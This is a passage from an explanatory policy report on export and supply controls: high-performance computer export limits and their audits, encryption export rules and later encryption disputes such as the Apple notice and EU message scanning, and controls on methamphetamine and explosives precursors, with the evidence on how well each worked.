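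A follow-up study, *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* (Goodman, Wolcott and Homer, 1998), sets out the premises behind the controls. Important military problems must require such computers, countries of concern must be capable of working on those problems, and the computers must have features that make control possible. A useful limit must therefore be above the speed available to everyone and below the speed that the important military work requires.

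That range was already narrow in 1995. Goodman and colleagues expected computers of 7,000 MTOPS to become uncontrollable within two years. Many American national security programs ran on computers of about that speed, and others ran on computers of 10,000 MTOPS or more. According to Johnson, the 1995 study also called for strict control of certain weapons research and testing applications at 20,000 MTOPS and above. The export limit rose above that level in August 2000.

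### What the auditors found missing

GAO agreed that computers were improving quickly, but it found little evidence for the claim that they could not be controlled. Goodman and colleagues had gathered information from computer companies and assumed that some machines would reach countries of concern. They considered the cost of preventing this intolerable but did not estimate it. They also gave only a wide range, from 200 to several thousand, for the number of machines that would be too many to track.

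The administration then justified further increases by calling computers "widely available" and "uncontrollable", terms that export law did not define, which made its decisions hard to check. In 1999, for example, the Defense Department said manufacturers would produce computers with four and eight processors in the millions. An industry forecast that GAO consulted put sales in 2000 at about 550,000 computers that could take four processors and under 200,000 that could take eight. Three of the largest sellers of eight-processor machines also said that customers had to come back to them to add processors.

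Officials based the limits on manufacturers' sales forecasts, which could be wrong. The president's report on the 190,000 MTOPS limit predicted that computers with 32 Intel Itanium processors would be widely available by early 2002. When GAO contacted the ten companies named in the report, only Unisys was making one. In 2001 the Commerce Department received 16 licence applications for computers of 85,000 MTOPS or more and approved 15 of them, so the old limit does not seem to have blocked many sales.

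GAO's most serious criticism was that nobody had worked out what rival countries could do with the computers. This was part of Goodman and colleagues' task, but Goodman said the government did not collect enough data for it. The administration raised the limits in 1996 without doing its own assessment.

An Energy Department study in June 1998 concluded that faster computers would help China's nuclear programme most, particularly if a treaty banned all testing. India and Pakistan could make better use of machines of 1,000 to 4,000 MTOPS because they had just gathered data from their own tests. Russia had less to gain because it had already tested extensively. A country building its first simple bomb needed only personal computers, and McLoughlin and Fergusson point out that the designers of the first atomic weapons used slide rules. The same export limit therefore applied to countries that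 posed very different levels of danger.

The Commerce Department replied that computers were not a "choke point" for military production. GAO had also considered whether foreign companies sold similar machines, which the department dismissed as a Cold War concept. GAO had found that American companies dominated the market and that their Japanese and German competitors also faced export controls, which suggested that control was still possible. But the United States generally did not restrict exports of the processors and other parts needed to build fast machines, so buyers could assemble their own even without a foreign supplier.

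GAO concluded in 2000 that controlling individual machines was ineffective because users could link machines into clusters. In 2002 it put more weight on how hard clusters were to use, and warned that a higher limit would let some countries buy machines they had struggled to build. Staff at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory had explained that running a cluster was harder than assembling one, because without a vendor's software people had to schedule the work and move the data by hand. The two positions are compatible if the limit no longer prevented access to fast computing but still made it slower and less convenient.

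People disagreed about the value of such delays, as they did over centrifuges. Cray, an American manufacturer, applied in 1990 to sell India a supercomputer, and the deal collapsed in 1993 after India had developed its own. Johnston reports that supporters of trade saw a lost sale and a new competitor, while supporters of export controls thought the delay had held back India's nuclear weapons work.

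### Sales to weapons laboratories

After the 1996 change, the number of licences the Commerce Department approved for these computers fell from 395 in fiscal year 1995 to 42 in 1997. Recorded exports rose from 301 machines to 3,330 over the same period, although the two counts use slightly different minimum speeds. GAO cautioned that the new rules might not explain all of the change.

Exporters now did much of the screening themselves, and it soon failed. In February 1997 Russia's atomic energy minister, Viktor Mikhailov, announced that his ministry had obtained several computers from the American company Silicon Graphics for Chelyabinsk-70, a nuclear weapons laboratory. Johnston cites press reports that the computers ran at about 4,500 MTOPS, more than twice the military limit, and the company had no licence for the sale. Its chief executive said Russian officials had told the company that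 the computers were for environmental science. But the laboratory's website mentioned its work on nuclear explosives, and a Commerce Department directory listed it as a weapons design facility.

Gary Milhollin, a campaigner against the spread of nuclear weapons, told Congress that the government probably learned of the sale only because Mikhailov boasted about it. He called the arrangement a "dishonor system" because exporters made money by not checking their customers too closely.

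IBM computers also reached Arzamas-16, another Russian weapons laboratory, after the American government had refused to license such sales. GAO counts 17 machines, and McLoughlin and Fergusson count 16. An IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty in 1998 and received the maximum fine of $8.5 million. The United States wanted the computers back, but after two years of negotiations Russia moved them to a new commercial computing centre in the same town.

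Congress passed the notification law in response to these cases. It let officials check buyers against intelligence that sellers did not have. A GAO review found that exporters had reported 938 proposed sales to supposedly civilian buyers in countries of concern, and that the government had let most go ahead without a licence.

A later GAO count covers all 4,092 computers approved for tier 3 countries between November 1997 and August 1999. Only 141 (3.4%) had needed a licence because the buyer or use might be sensitive. The share was 70% for India but 2.5% for China, which received far more machines. Chinese buyers may have been mostly civilian, but officials and exporters also had trouble telling whether a buyer was civilian, since many of China's state-owned companies had close ties to its military.

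### Checking a computer after delivery

The law also required officials to visit computers in tier 3 countries after delivery. In fiscal year 1998 exporters shipped 390 computers that needed a visit, and the Commerce Department completed 104 of the visits. Nearly two-thirds of the rest involved China, which did not agree to visits until June 1998. By January 2002 more than 700 visits were outstanding there, although McLoughlin and Fergusson note that some were for computers too old to still be controlled.

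All 104 completed checks were favourable, but a visit mainly confirms that a computer is still where it is supposed to be. Experts at the Energy Department's laboratories told GAO that an owner could easily hide what the computer was doing. To find out, specialists would have to study its internal data, which would be expensive and intrusive.

The visits still had some value, because one unfinished check found that two computers might have gone to a military user. Some licences allowed stronger measures, such as remote monitoring and inspections at short notice, but Commerce officials told GAO in 1998 that they used neither. They regarded monitoring as the exporter's responsibility.

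### A new unit of speed

By 2000, government and industry experts agreed that MTOPS was out of date. The measure ignored how quickly a computer retrieved data from memory and how well its parts were connected, both of which affect its real speed. Some people still preferred an imperfect standard to none. In January 2001, President Clinton supported ending the controls, but the notification law required them. In May 2003, the House of Representatives voted 217 to 207 against repealing the law's requirements.

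The United States had raised its limit to 190,000 without the agreement of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 33 countries that coordinated export controls. The other members' limit was still 28,000, so American exporters could sell faster machines without a licence than their foreign competitors could. The group revised its own list that December, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *High Performance Computer Update* (2003) records that the general American control level then rose from 28,000 to 190,000 as well.

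In December 2005 the group replaced MTOPS with "adjusted peak performance", which counts only additions and multiplications of high-precision numbers and is measured in weighted teraflops, a unit based on trillions of operations per second. The United States adopted the measure and new control levels in April 2006 through the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006). Critics had warned that another measure of speed would have the same weakness as the old one. In December 2009 the group agreed to raise the new limit too, according to Visual Compliance's *Export Controls for High Performance Computers*.

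## Encryption: export controls on something anyone could copy

Encryption scrambles information so that only someone with the right key can read it. It protects bank payments, medical records and private messages, but it can also hide the plans of criminals and foreign armies. In the 1990s the United States classed strong encryption as a weapon and tried to stop companies and programmers from exporting it. This was harder to enforce than export limits on computers, which someone had to build and ship, because an encryption program could be copied and sent abroad in seconds.

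### Why key length matters

An encryption program uses a key, a string of binary digits (bits), to turn a message into text that looks random. The method is usually public, so secrecy depends on the key. An eavesdropper can always try every possible key until one works. A key of *n* bits has 2ⁿ possible values, so each added bit doubles the work.

The table shows how long it would take to try every key at about 90 billion keys a second, the speed of a machine that campaigners built in 1998. On average, a search finds the key in half that time.

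| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | about 1.1 trillion | 12 seconds |
| 56 bits | about 72,000 trillion | 9 days |
| 128 bits | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ | about 10²⁰ years |

A longer key adds almost no work for the user, but each extra bit cancels out one doubling in the attacker's computer speed. If speeds double every 15 to 19 months, as they did for desktop computers around 2000, going from 40 to 56 bits offsets 20 to 25 years of speed gains, and going from 56 to 128 bits offsets another 90 years or more.

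These figures apply only if the attacker has no shortcut, such as a weakness in the method or a stolen key. Public-key systems, in which one key is published and the other kept secret, can be attacked with mathematical shortcuts, so they need much longer keys. A 512-bit public-key system can be far weaker than an ordinary system with a 128-bit key.

### Weapons rules for software

The United States put encryption on its Munitions List, so exporters needed a licence from the State Department. Americans could use encryption of any strength within the country. From 1992 companies could export some products fairly easily if the keys were no longer than 40 bits. Netscape, which made an early web browser, therefore offered a 128-bit version to Americans and a 40-bit version to everyone else.

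In 1991 Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released a free encryption program called Pretty Good Privacy (PGP). He rushed the release because a Senate bill urged communications companies to make sure the government could read messages. Copies of PGP soon appeared abroad, and in 1993 the Customs Service began investigating whether Zimmermann had exported a munition without a licence. The case ended in 1996 without an indictment (Congressional Research Service, *Law Enforcement and Technology*).

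The export rules did not restrict printed books. The State Department let an engineer, Philip Karn, export a textbook containing encryption code but not a disk with the same code. MIT Press published PGP's code as a book in 1995, and two years later volunteers in Europe scanned a printed copy of a newer version to rebuild the program legally.

In April 1993 the Clinton administration also proposed a built-in control, the Clipper chip, which would encrypt phone calls with an 80-bit key. Two government agencies would each hold half of every chip's key, and police with legal authority could obtain both halves. Each call carried a data field that identified the chip and was protected by a 16-bit checksum (a short code for detecting errors). In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that a user could forge the field by trying up to 65,536 values. The call would still be encrypted, but the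 police could not find the key.

Using the chip was voluntary, and foreign customers had little reason to buy a phone that American agencies could unlock. Few people outside the government bought one.

### Breaking the permitted keys

While officials argued about longer keys, researchers and volunteers showed that shorter ones gave little protection. The Data Encryption Standard, which the US government had adopted in 1977, used the 56-bit keys in the table.

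| Date | Key | Who broke it | Time | Resources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 1995 | 40-bit | Damien Doligez, a researcher in France | 8 days | About 120 workstations and a few larger computers |
| January 1997 | 40-bit | Ian Goldberg, a graduate student | 3.5 hours | About 250 workstations |
| June 1997 | 56-bit | Volunteers linked over the internet | Under 5 months | Thousands of ordinary computers |
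| July 1998 | 56-bit | Electronic Frontier Foundation, a campaign group | 56 hours | One purpose-built machine costing under $250,000 |

Netscape valued the computing time in the first attack at about $10,000 and presented this as reassuring. But Doligez had used otherwise idle machines, so the real cost was much lower.

The 1998 machine was also reusable. If it ran for a year and took an average of four and a half days per key, the hardware would cost roughly $3,000 per key. That was too much to spend on reading a stranger's email, but a small expense for someone stealing a bank's secrets.

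### Bernstein v. United States and the end of the controls

In 1992 Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at the University of California, Berkeley, asked the State Department about publishing an encryption method and its code. Officials told him he would need an export licence. Bernstein sued in 1995, arguing that code expresses ideas and that the licence rule therefore violated the constitutional right to free speech.

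A federal judge ruled in 1996 that source code, the form of a program that people write and read, counts as speech. In May 1999 an appeals panel held, two to one, that the export licensing system was an unlawful prior restraint, meaning a requirement to get official permission before speaking. The panel objected that officials had almost unlimited discretion and applicants could not get prompt review in court.

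The ruling did not become a lasting precedent because the full appeals court withdrew it to rehear the case, and the government relaxed the rules before the rehearing. Karn had already lost a similar case over the disk. But in 2000 another appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* that source code has free-speech protection, an argument that people now extend to the published parameters of AI models.

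The government had been loosening the controls in stages since 1996, when it moved authority over most encryption exports to the Commerce Department. Companies could then export 56-bit products if they promised to develop a way for the authorities to recover keys, a condition the government dropped in 1998. From January 2000, companies could sell mass-market products with keys of any length to most countries after a single technical review. Programmers could post publicly available source code online if they notified the government. Sales to a few countries under embargo remained illegal.

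Encryption needs only instructions and an ordinary computer, so it has no equivalent of enriched uranium. Once the instructions were public, governments had no small group of suppliers to supervise. Foreign companies also sold their own encryption products, and researchers at George Washington University counted 805 of them in 35 countries in 1999. In 1998, the United States had persuaded the Wassenaar Arrangement to restrict mass-market encryption above 64 bits, but the group dropped that limit in 2000.

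Commercial pressure probably mattered more than the court cases, because the government began to relax the rules before it lost on appeal. Online shops needed to protect card numbers, and American software companies did not want to offer foreign customers an inferior product. A National Research Council committee concluded in 1996 that the benefits of wider use of encryption outweighed the disadvantages, even considering the needs of police and intelligence agencies.

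The controls had some effect while they lasted. Most people use whatever a product comes with, so many foreign Netscape users had 40-bit protection even though PGP was free. This may have helped American intelligence agencies read ordinary traffic, although there is no public record from which to measure the benefit. The controls were least effective against the careful adversaries who most worried officials, because those adversaries could install stronger encryption.

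### Weak keys that outlived the rules

Web servers kept support for the old export keys long after 2000 so that older browsers could still connect. In 2015 researchers found two ways to exploit this.

In the first attack, called FREAK, an attacker who could intercept the connection between a browser and a server changed the browser's opening request to one for export-grade encryption. The server replied with a 512-bit public key, and a bug made some browsers accept it even though they had not requested it. Researchers could break such a key in about seven hours with roughly $100 of rented computing. Many servers reused the same key for long periods, so breaking one key could expose many connections. More than a third of servers with browser-trusted certificates were vulnerable.

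The second attack, Logjam, exploited a similar weakness in another way of agreeing on keys. After about a week of preparation, an attacker could break individual connections in around a minute. About 8% of the million most popular websites were vulnerable.

The government had weakened the keys to make foreigners easier to spy on, but this exposed Americans too. The National Security Agency's public website was among the sites vulnerable to the FREAK attack.

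### Did the police go dark?

Police have long warned that encryption would stop them from reading messages even when a judge had authorised them to. The FBI calls this "going dark". American wiretap records provide a direct but incomplete test of this warning, because federal law requires prosecutors to report how many wiretaps encountered encryption.

For years the warning looked exaggerated. *Government wiretaps were foiled by encryption for the first time in 2012* reports that investigators met encryption in 109 cases between 2000 and 2011 and that it never blocked them. In 2012 it blocked them in four of 15 cases. The Intercept's *Official tally of wiretaps belies government scare stories about encryption* (2016) noted that the count for 2015 was equally low. The situation had changed completely by the time of the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Wiretap Report 2025*.

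| Year | Wiretaps authorised | Wiretaps that met encryption | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 3,395 | 15 | 0.4% |
| 2015 | 4,148 | 13 | 0.3% |
| 2025 | 1,735 | 525 | 30% |

Officials could not decipher the messages in 486 of the 525 cases. The 30% is probably an underestimate, because the total includes 329 authorised wiretaps for which prosecutors had supplied no data. Without those, the share is about 37%. The Intercept was right about 2015, but the count did not stay low over the next decade.

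Strong encryption had been free since 1991, but it spread slowly because it was hard to use. In a 1999 study, Alma Whitten and Doug Tygar gave 12 people 90 minutes to sign and encrypt an email with PGP, and only a third succeeded. Encryption became common once companies built it into products people already used. In 2016 WhatsApp turned on end-to-end encryption for about a billion users, so that only the sender and recipient of a message held the keys. Investigators using wiretaps under state law encountered encryption 7 times in 2015, 184 times in 2020 and 258 times in 2024, according to the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts.

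The wiretap figures may understate the problem, because police are unlikely to apply for a wiretap on an app whose messages they know they cannot read. But an unreadable message does not necessarily ruin an investigation. Investigators may still intercept ordinary calls from the same phone, and they reported 5,633 arrests from wiretaps that ended in 2025. Other official evidence has been less reliable. The FBI said it could not open nearly 7,800 phones in one year, then admitted in 2018 that it had counted many of them more than once.

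Police also found other sources of evidence. The debate was first about live communications but expanded to include stored data, according to the Congressional Research Service. In 2016 the FBI went to court to make Apple help it open an iPhone used by one of the attackers in a mass shooting in San Bernardino, California. It dropped the case when an outside company found a way in. By 2020, according to the research group Upturn, at least 2,000 American police agencies had bought tools for extracting data from phones. Encryption also usually leaves metadata readable, such as who contacted whom and when.

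Police also exploited criminals' use of specialised phones. French and Dutch investigators broke into EncroChat, an encrypted phone network, in 2020, and by 2023 the European police agency Europol had linked the operation to more than 6,500 arrests. The FBI secretly ran its own encrypted phone service, ANOM, which sold about 12,000 devices. Both operations succeeded because many suspects relied on one small supplier.

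### Orders to Apple

Most people now get their encryption from a few large companies, which gives governments a chokepoint they lacked in the 1990s. Britain's Investigatory Powers Act 2016 lets ministers give a company a "technical capability notice", a secret order to keep the ability to help investigators. In February 2025 newspapers reported that Apple had received one.

The dispute is about Advanced Data Protection, an optional feature for iCloud, Apple's online storage service. anoni.net's *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026) explains that Apple normally holds the keys to a user's backups and photos. When the feature is on, only the user's devices hold the keys, so Apple cannot hand over readable data. Apple responded to the notice by withdrawing the feature in Britain, though it remains available elsewhere.

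The first order apparently covered iCloud customers anywhere in the world, according to a court filing cited in Computer Weekly's *Court dismisses Apple’s appeal against Home Office backdoor*. In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then the US director of national intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand for Americans' data. The Financial Times then reported that Britain had issued a second order in September, thought to cover only British users.

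For almost two years, ministers refused to confirm that the government had given Apple a notice. On 19 November 2026 the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, a court that hears national security cases, ruled that it had. The judges, Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson (2026), kept the notice's contents secret. Nobody has yet ruled on whether the notice is lawful, and the judges expect a full hearing in the first half of 2027.

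In a statement quoted in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* (Martin, 2026), the government compared the power to a judge's power to authorise a search of a suspect's home, car or parcels. It said Apple had helped police for years and that the notice "simply requires that they maintain the ability to do so". It added that elected governments and judges should make decisions about public safety, and that officials never get direct access to a company's systems.

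Apple questions whether the law allows ministers to regulate the security features it offers, and whether the intrusion on privacy is proportionate. Security researchers object more broadly that thieves and hostile governments can also use a way in created for the police. They can cite a 2024 disclosure by American officials that Chinese hackers had broken into telephone companies and copied information about court-ordered surveillance.

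Users might also switch to other products. A 2016 survey by Bruce Schneier and colleagues found 546 encryption products from outside the United States. Officials at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, argued in 2018 that criminals would not simply change services if they learned that investigators had access. Some criminals will pay for special protection, as EncroChat's customers did, but many others probably use whatever is on their phone. The notice's main visible effect so far has been to weaken British users' protection against hackers. There are no public figures on how much evidence it has preserved for the police.

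### Scanning messages in the European Union

The EU has considered searching for illegal material without waiting for a suspect. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a law against child sexual abuse that would have included scanning encrypted messages, as anoni.net's *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026) recounts. Because a company cannot read end-to-end encrypted messages as they pass through its servers, it would need client-side scanning, in which software on the phone checks the content before encryption or after decryption.

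Child-protection groups want services to keep looking for abuse. The Internet Watch Foundation, which works to remove images of child abuse from the internet, says matching files against known images is effective and protects privacy, according to *歐盟 Chat Control 協商裡的加密與自願掃描範圍* (2026), the Chinese edition of the same summary. Matching cannot find new images or grooming, in which an adult approaches a child for abuse. Several governments want to let companies search for these too, and Spain cited a group that had found more than 1,000 abuse videos on TikTok.

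Security researchers object that scanning every phone amounts to mass interception, even if the software runs on the user's own device. The campaigner Breyer (2026) reports in *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* that nearly 600 scientists signed an open letter against indiscriminate scanning. Scanning would also flag many innocent messages. At an error rate of one in 100,000, a service carrying 10 billion messages a day would produce 100,000 false alarms daily. Matching known images should cause fewer errors than using software to classify new photos or conversations.

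The EU's national governments had dropped compulsory scanning of all messages from their position by November 2025. In July 2026 the EU adopted a temporary rule that lets companies scan messages voluntarily but exempts end-to-end encrypted apps such as WhatsApp and Signal (Euronews, *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028*, 2026).

Negotiators have yet to agree on a permanent law. The European Parliament wants compulsory searches aimed at suspects, while national governments and the Commission want to make voluntary scanning permanent. Negotiators had provisionally excluded encrypted messages. But Ireland, which chairs the governments' side, has proposed removing the explicit protection for these messages from the rules on voluntary scanning, Reuter (2026) reports in *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung*. The German Bar Association warns that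 this could lead to client-side scanning. The next talks are due on 8 December 2026. If they fail, the temporary rule will still apply until 3 April 2028.

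## Drug and explosive ingredients: controls on ordinary purchases

Unlike copying an encryption program, making illegal drugs or a home-made bomb uses up ingredients that someone has to buy. Governments can therefore try to prevent it by controlling those ingredients, which regulators call precursors. This is difficult when many people also buy the ingredients for lawful uses. Some cold medicines contain a chemical that illegal laboratories turn into methamphetamine, an addictive stimulant, and some household cleaning and gardening products contain chemicals used in home-made explosives.

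Authorities can restrict sales of drug ingredients by a few wholesalers or to every retail customer. The United States has tried both with methamphetamine ingredients, and economists have measured the results.

### Two suppliers close in 1995

Making methamphetamine is fairly simple, but making its key ingredients, ephedrine and pseudoephedrine, requires a complex industrial plant, as Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg (2013) explain in *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?* Production is therefore concentrated, which makes the supply easier to regulate. Congress began to regulate the ingredients in 1988, and in 1993 it gave the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) more oversight of suppliers.

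In mid-1995 the DEA shut down two companies that appear to have supplied more than half of the ingredients for American methamphetamine. *The War on Drugs* (Dobkin and Nicosia, 2009) used the closures to study what happens when a drug suddenly becomes scarce. Drug enforcement is usually hard to evaluate because police often respond to changes in the market. When a rise in drug use prompts a crackdown, for example, the crackdown can appear to have caused the rise. The 1995 closures were so large and abrupt that they probably caused any sharp change immediately afterwards.

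Dobkin and Nicosia compared records, many of them from California, from before and after the closures. The records covered the drug's price and purity, hospital and treatment admissions, drug use among people under arrest, and crime.

| Outcome | Change after the closures | Time to return to the old level, or close to it |
|---|---|---|
| Price | Tripled | 4 months |
| Purity | Fell from 90% to 20% | 18 months |
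| Amphetamine-related hospital admissions | Fell 50% | 18 months |
| Amphetamine-related treatment admissions | Fell 35% | 18 months |
| Felony methamphetamine arrests | Fell 50% | 18 months |

Methamphetamine use among arrestees also fell by 55%, but there was no evidence of a substantial fall in property or violent crime. This weakens the claim that the drug was a major cause of such crime, although some users may have stolen more while the price was high.

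A weaker drug is not always safer. A witness before the U.S. Sentencing Commission (2025) argued that a purer, more predictable supply may be better for users' health because they know what they are taking. In 1995, however, hospital admissions fell along with purity.

The benefit was large but brief. If the fall in hospital admissions faded steadily over 18 months, the closures prevented about four and a half months' worth of California's normal admissions.

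The evidence for the initial drop is stronger than the evidence about why it faded. Dobkin and Nicosia relied mainly on changes over time, so other changes in the drug market or in drug policy could have affected the later months. The later study ranks the closures and a heroin shortage in Australia as probably the largest and most abrupt disruptions of a drug supply in any developed country in 40 years, so ordinary enforcement is unlikely to achieve as much.

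### Limits at the pharmacy counter

Methamphetamine producers kept moving to sources that the law did not yet cover. The 1988 law regulated bulk powder but not finished medicines, and the 1993 law added some tablets. Laws passed in 1996 and 2000 tightened the limits on medicines but exempted some retail packaging. Many American laboratories eventually got their ingredients from ordinary shops.

Then, between 2004 and 2006, 35 states limited how much of these medicines a customer could buy and made shops keep them behind the counter or in a locked cabinet. Most also made buyers show identification, and 24 required a logbook to stop people from getting around the limit with repeated purchases. Congress applied similar rules nationwide in the Combat Methamphetamine Epidemic Act, which became law on 9 March 2006, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Methamphetamine*.

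Because the states acted in different months, Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg could compare states that had the rules with states that did not have them yet. Their basic equation for state *s* in month *t* is:

*Y_st = β × OTC_st + α_s + γ_t + ε_st*

*Y* is an outcome, such as the number of laboratories police discovered. *OTC* is 1 if the state restricted over-the-counter sales that month and 0 otherwise. *α* accounts for lasting differences between states, *γ* accounts for nationwide changes in a given month, and *ε* is unexplained variation. *β* is the effect of the rules.

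These adjustments matter because the number of laboratories was already falling before most states acted. By 2007 police were finding fewer than half as many as before 2004, but by the study's estimate the rules reduced the number by only 36%. The estimated reduction was 32% for the smallest laboratories, 54% for medium-sized ones and 22% for the largest, though the last figure was too uncertain to rule out no effect.

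The 36% may understate the drop in laboratories. Police never find every laboratory, and the logbooks may have helped them find a larger share, because some forces visited people whose names kept appearing. If half of all laboratories closed and police became 10% more likely to find each of the rest, discoveries would fall by only 45%.

The rules had no visible effect on users. A gram cost $49 on average, and estimates of how much the rules changed that price ranged from a fall of $1.83 to a rise of $2.89. Purity rose slightly, if it changed at all, perhaps because better producers had replaced worse ones. Dobkin and colleagues also found no significant change in positive drug tests at workplaces and hospitals, or in arrests for the class of drugs that includes methamphetamine. Their workplace data stop in April 2006, too early to show much about the last states to act, but their hospital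 data run to the end of 2007.

The most likely explanation is that imports replaced the lost domestic production. The study estimates that the rules cut a state's production capacity by about 26%. It also cites DEA figures suggesting that imports, probably from Mexico, supplied about 53% of American methamphetamine in 2004. Domestic laboratories therefore supplied at most 47%, and losing 26% of that would have removed about 12% of the total. Foreign producers could have filled the gap by increasing their shipments by less than a quarter. This calculation is rough because a laboratory's capacity is not the same as its output.

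The study infers displacement from falling local production and steady use; it did not track imports. The DEA's evidence that imports from Mexico rose at around the same time supports the inference.

The harms that fell came mainly from making the drug. Home laboratories can catch fire or explode, and they leave toxic waste, so closing a third of them was useful even if nobody stopped using the drug. The evidence on other crime conflicts. *Drugs and Crime in the US* (D'Este 2015), a preliminary paper, found almost the same fall in laboratories, 37%, but also a fall of 8% to 16% in property and violent crime. If both studies are right, the crime probably came from the laboratories and the people around them, since overall use did not change.

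### Who a purchase limit stops

Purchase limits work best against someone who buys alone, in small amounts, and has no other supplier. Cunningham, Finlay and Stoecker describe organised rings that evaded the limits by having each member buy less than the legal maximum. They also describe a steady increase in domestic methamphetamine production after an initial fall. Some states responded with databases that combine sales from every pharmacy. According to *Willingness-To-Accept Pharmaceutical Retail Inconvenience*, Oregon in 2006 and Mississippi in 2010 went further by requiring a doctor's prescription for pseudoephedrine.

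Large producers do not use pharmacies. The American research article *Methamphetamine abuse* notes that small laboratories far outnumbered large ones, but that large ones in California and Mexico made most of the drug. Counting closed laboratories therefore exaggerates the controls' effect on supply. As the small ones closed, police in many areas saw more signs that organised traffickers, largely from Mexico, were meeting the demand.

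A similar change happened in the Czech Republic, where small producers had dominated the methamphetamine market. *The Identification of Precursor Regulation Impact on the Methamphetamine Market* found that organised criminals and foreign nationals became more involved after the country regulated precursors, but found no sign that poisonings fell. Purchase limits can therefore remove the weakest producers and leave the market to groups that are harder to police.

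The American supply today comes largely from such groups. The DEA's *2025 National Drug Threat Assessment* treats Mexican cartels as the main threat in both methamphetamine and fentanyl, a synthetic opioid. One broker's supply chain carried more than 5 million kilograms of chemicals from China to Mexican traffickers in under four years, according to Service to America Medals, an awards programme that honoured the investigators. That is over three tonnes a day, and none of it would appear in an American pharmacy's logbook. The broker was sentenced in 2024 to nearly 19 years in prison.

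Evidence given to the Sentencing Commission put the average purity of methamphetamine at 96.6% in 2022, higher than before the 1995 closures. Another witness told the Commission that the drug's availability, use and overdoses had all increased over the previous 10 to 15 years. These trends show that the pharmacy rules failed to keep the drug scarce, though use might have grown even faster without them.

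Closing another big supplier might not work as well as it did in 1995. Midgette and Reuter (2024) argue that synthetic drugs are hard to control because they are cheap and difficult to detect, and because producers can choose among many chemicals. Regulators therefore have to keep adding to their lists. The EUDA (2026), the European Union's drugs agency, reports that the EU added nine precursors to its controls from 18 September 2026. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed replacing the EU's drug-precursor laws and published an *Impact Assessment Report* with the proposal.

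Researchers also now find it harder to tell whether such controls work, because they have lost access to the DEA database of drug prices and purity, on which studies like those of Dobkin and colleagues depend. Midgette and Reuter want the American government to restore that access.

Lawful customers bear most of the inconvenience. Someone who wants pseudoephedrine for a blocked nose has to ask at the counter, show identification and have the sale recorded or, in a state that requires a prescription, visit a doctor. Many choose another medicine. *Evaluation of pseudoephedrine pharmacy sales before and after mandatory recording requirements*, a study of Western Australia, found that pharmacies refused fewer sales once recording became compulsory, possibly because illicit buyers had stopped trying. According to the study, however, customers may also have turned to phenylephrine, a less effective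 decongestant. In 2023 advisers to the US Food and Drug Administration concluded that the evidence did not show that phenylephrine works when swallowed at the recommended dose.

### Explosives: licences and suspicious sales

A drug producer needs new ingredients every month, so sales logs can show a pattern of purchases, whereas a bomber may need to buy only once. But a lone bomber usually has no wholesaler or foreign supplier as an alternative to shops, and so resembles the small buyers whom retail controls stop most often.

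The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1148*, which has applied since February 2021, divides explosives precursors into two groups. Members of the public may not buy chemicals in the more dangerous group above set strengths unless their country issues licences and they hold one. Anyone may buy chemicals in the other group, but sellers must watch for suspicious purchases.

An applicant for a licence must show a legitimate need. The authorities must also screen the applicant for security risks, including through a criminal background check, according to EUbusiness's summary of the rules. A 2013 regulation had also let countries allow sales to anyone whose details the seller recorded. The 2019 version removed that option, which had created a record of buyers without any check on whether they should have the chemicals.

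Businesses and farmers do not need a licence. Instead, the seller checks their identity, trade and intended use, much as synthetic DNA companies screen their customers. A buyer could pass this check by lying about its business. Russia's weapons laboratory told a similar lie when it bought American computers, claiming they were for "environmental science".

Shops and online marketplaces must report suspicious transactions involving either group of chemicals. A seller should be suspicious if, for example, a customer cannot explain what the chemical is for, wants an unusual amount for private use, refuses to show identification or insists on paying a large sum in cash. The seller may refuse the sale, but whether or not it does, it must report the transaction to a national contact point within 24 hours. Sellers must also report significant thefts and disappearances.

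These reports depend on a shop worker's judgement, unlike American banks' automatic cash reports. This spares many harmless customers, but the system's effectiveness depends on how well thousands of shop workers are trained. The number of reports is a poor measure of success, because an increase could reflect more plots, greater vigilance by sellers or more false alarms.

There is little evidence that the rules prevent attacks. The European Commission evaluated the 2013 regulation before proposing the new one. According to the new regulation's preamble, the old rules had helped to reduce the threat but needed strengthening. A later Commission report lists attacks with home-made explosives in Paris in 2015, Brussels in 2016, Manchester and Parsons Green (in London) in 2017, and Lyon in 2019. The 2013 regulation was in force during all of them. It may have stopped other attacks, but it did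 not keep explosives from every determined attacker.

The 2019 regulation required another evaluation by 2 February 2026, but the Commission does not appear to have published one. Even a careful evaluation would have much less data than the methamphetamine studies, because hospitals admit drug users every day and bombings are rare. If the Commission's list is complete, there were five attacks from 2015 to 2019. Even if the underlying risk stayed the same, there would be about a 12% chance of two or fewer in the next five years, so a fall of more than half could easily be luck.

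Evaluators may learn more by studying the steps before an attack. For example, they could send test buyers to shops and websites and count how many sellers ask for a licence. That would show whether the controls operate as intended, though not how many attacks they prevent.

### The American chemical-site programme

The United States also tried to protect chemicals before they reached a customer. In 2007 it set up the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards, a programme that GAO describes in a report on chemical security. Companies had to tell the government which dangerous chemicals they held. High-risk sites then had to follow a security plan and accept inspections. A warehouse or factory that holds tonnes of a chemical attracts thieves more than a shop shelf does, and there are far fewer such sites than customers.

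The programme ended because Congress did not renew its legal authority, which had expired by 28 July 2023. The House of Representatives voted 409 to 1 to extend it, but Senator Rand Paul blocked quick passage in the Senate, according to Axios' *So long CFATS for now* (2023). CISA, the agency that ran the programme, says in *Actions to Improve Chemical Facility Safety and Security* that it can no longer inspect sites, make companies report their chemicals or enforce security plans.

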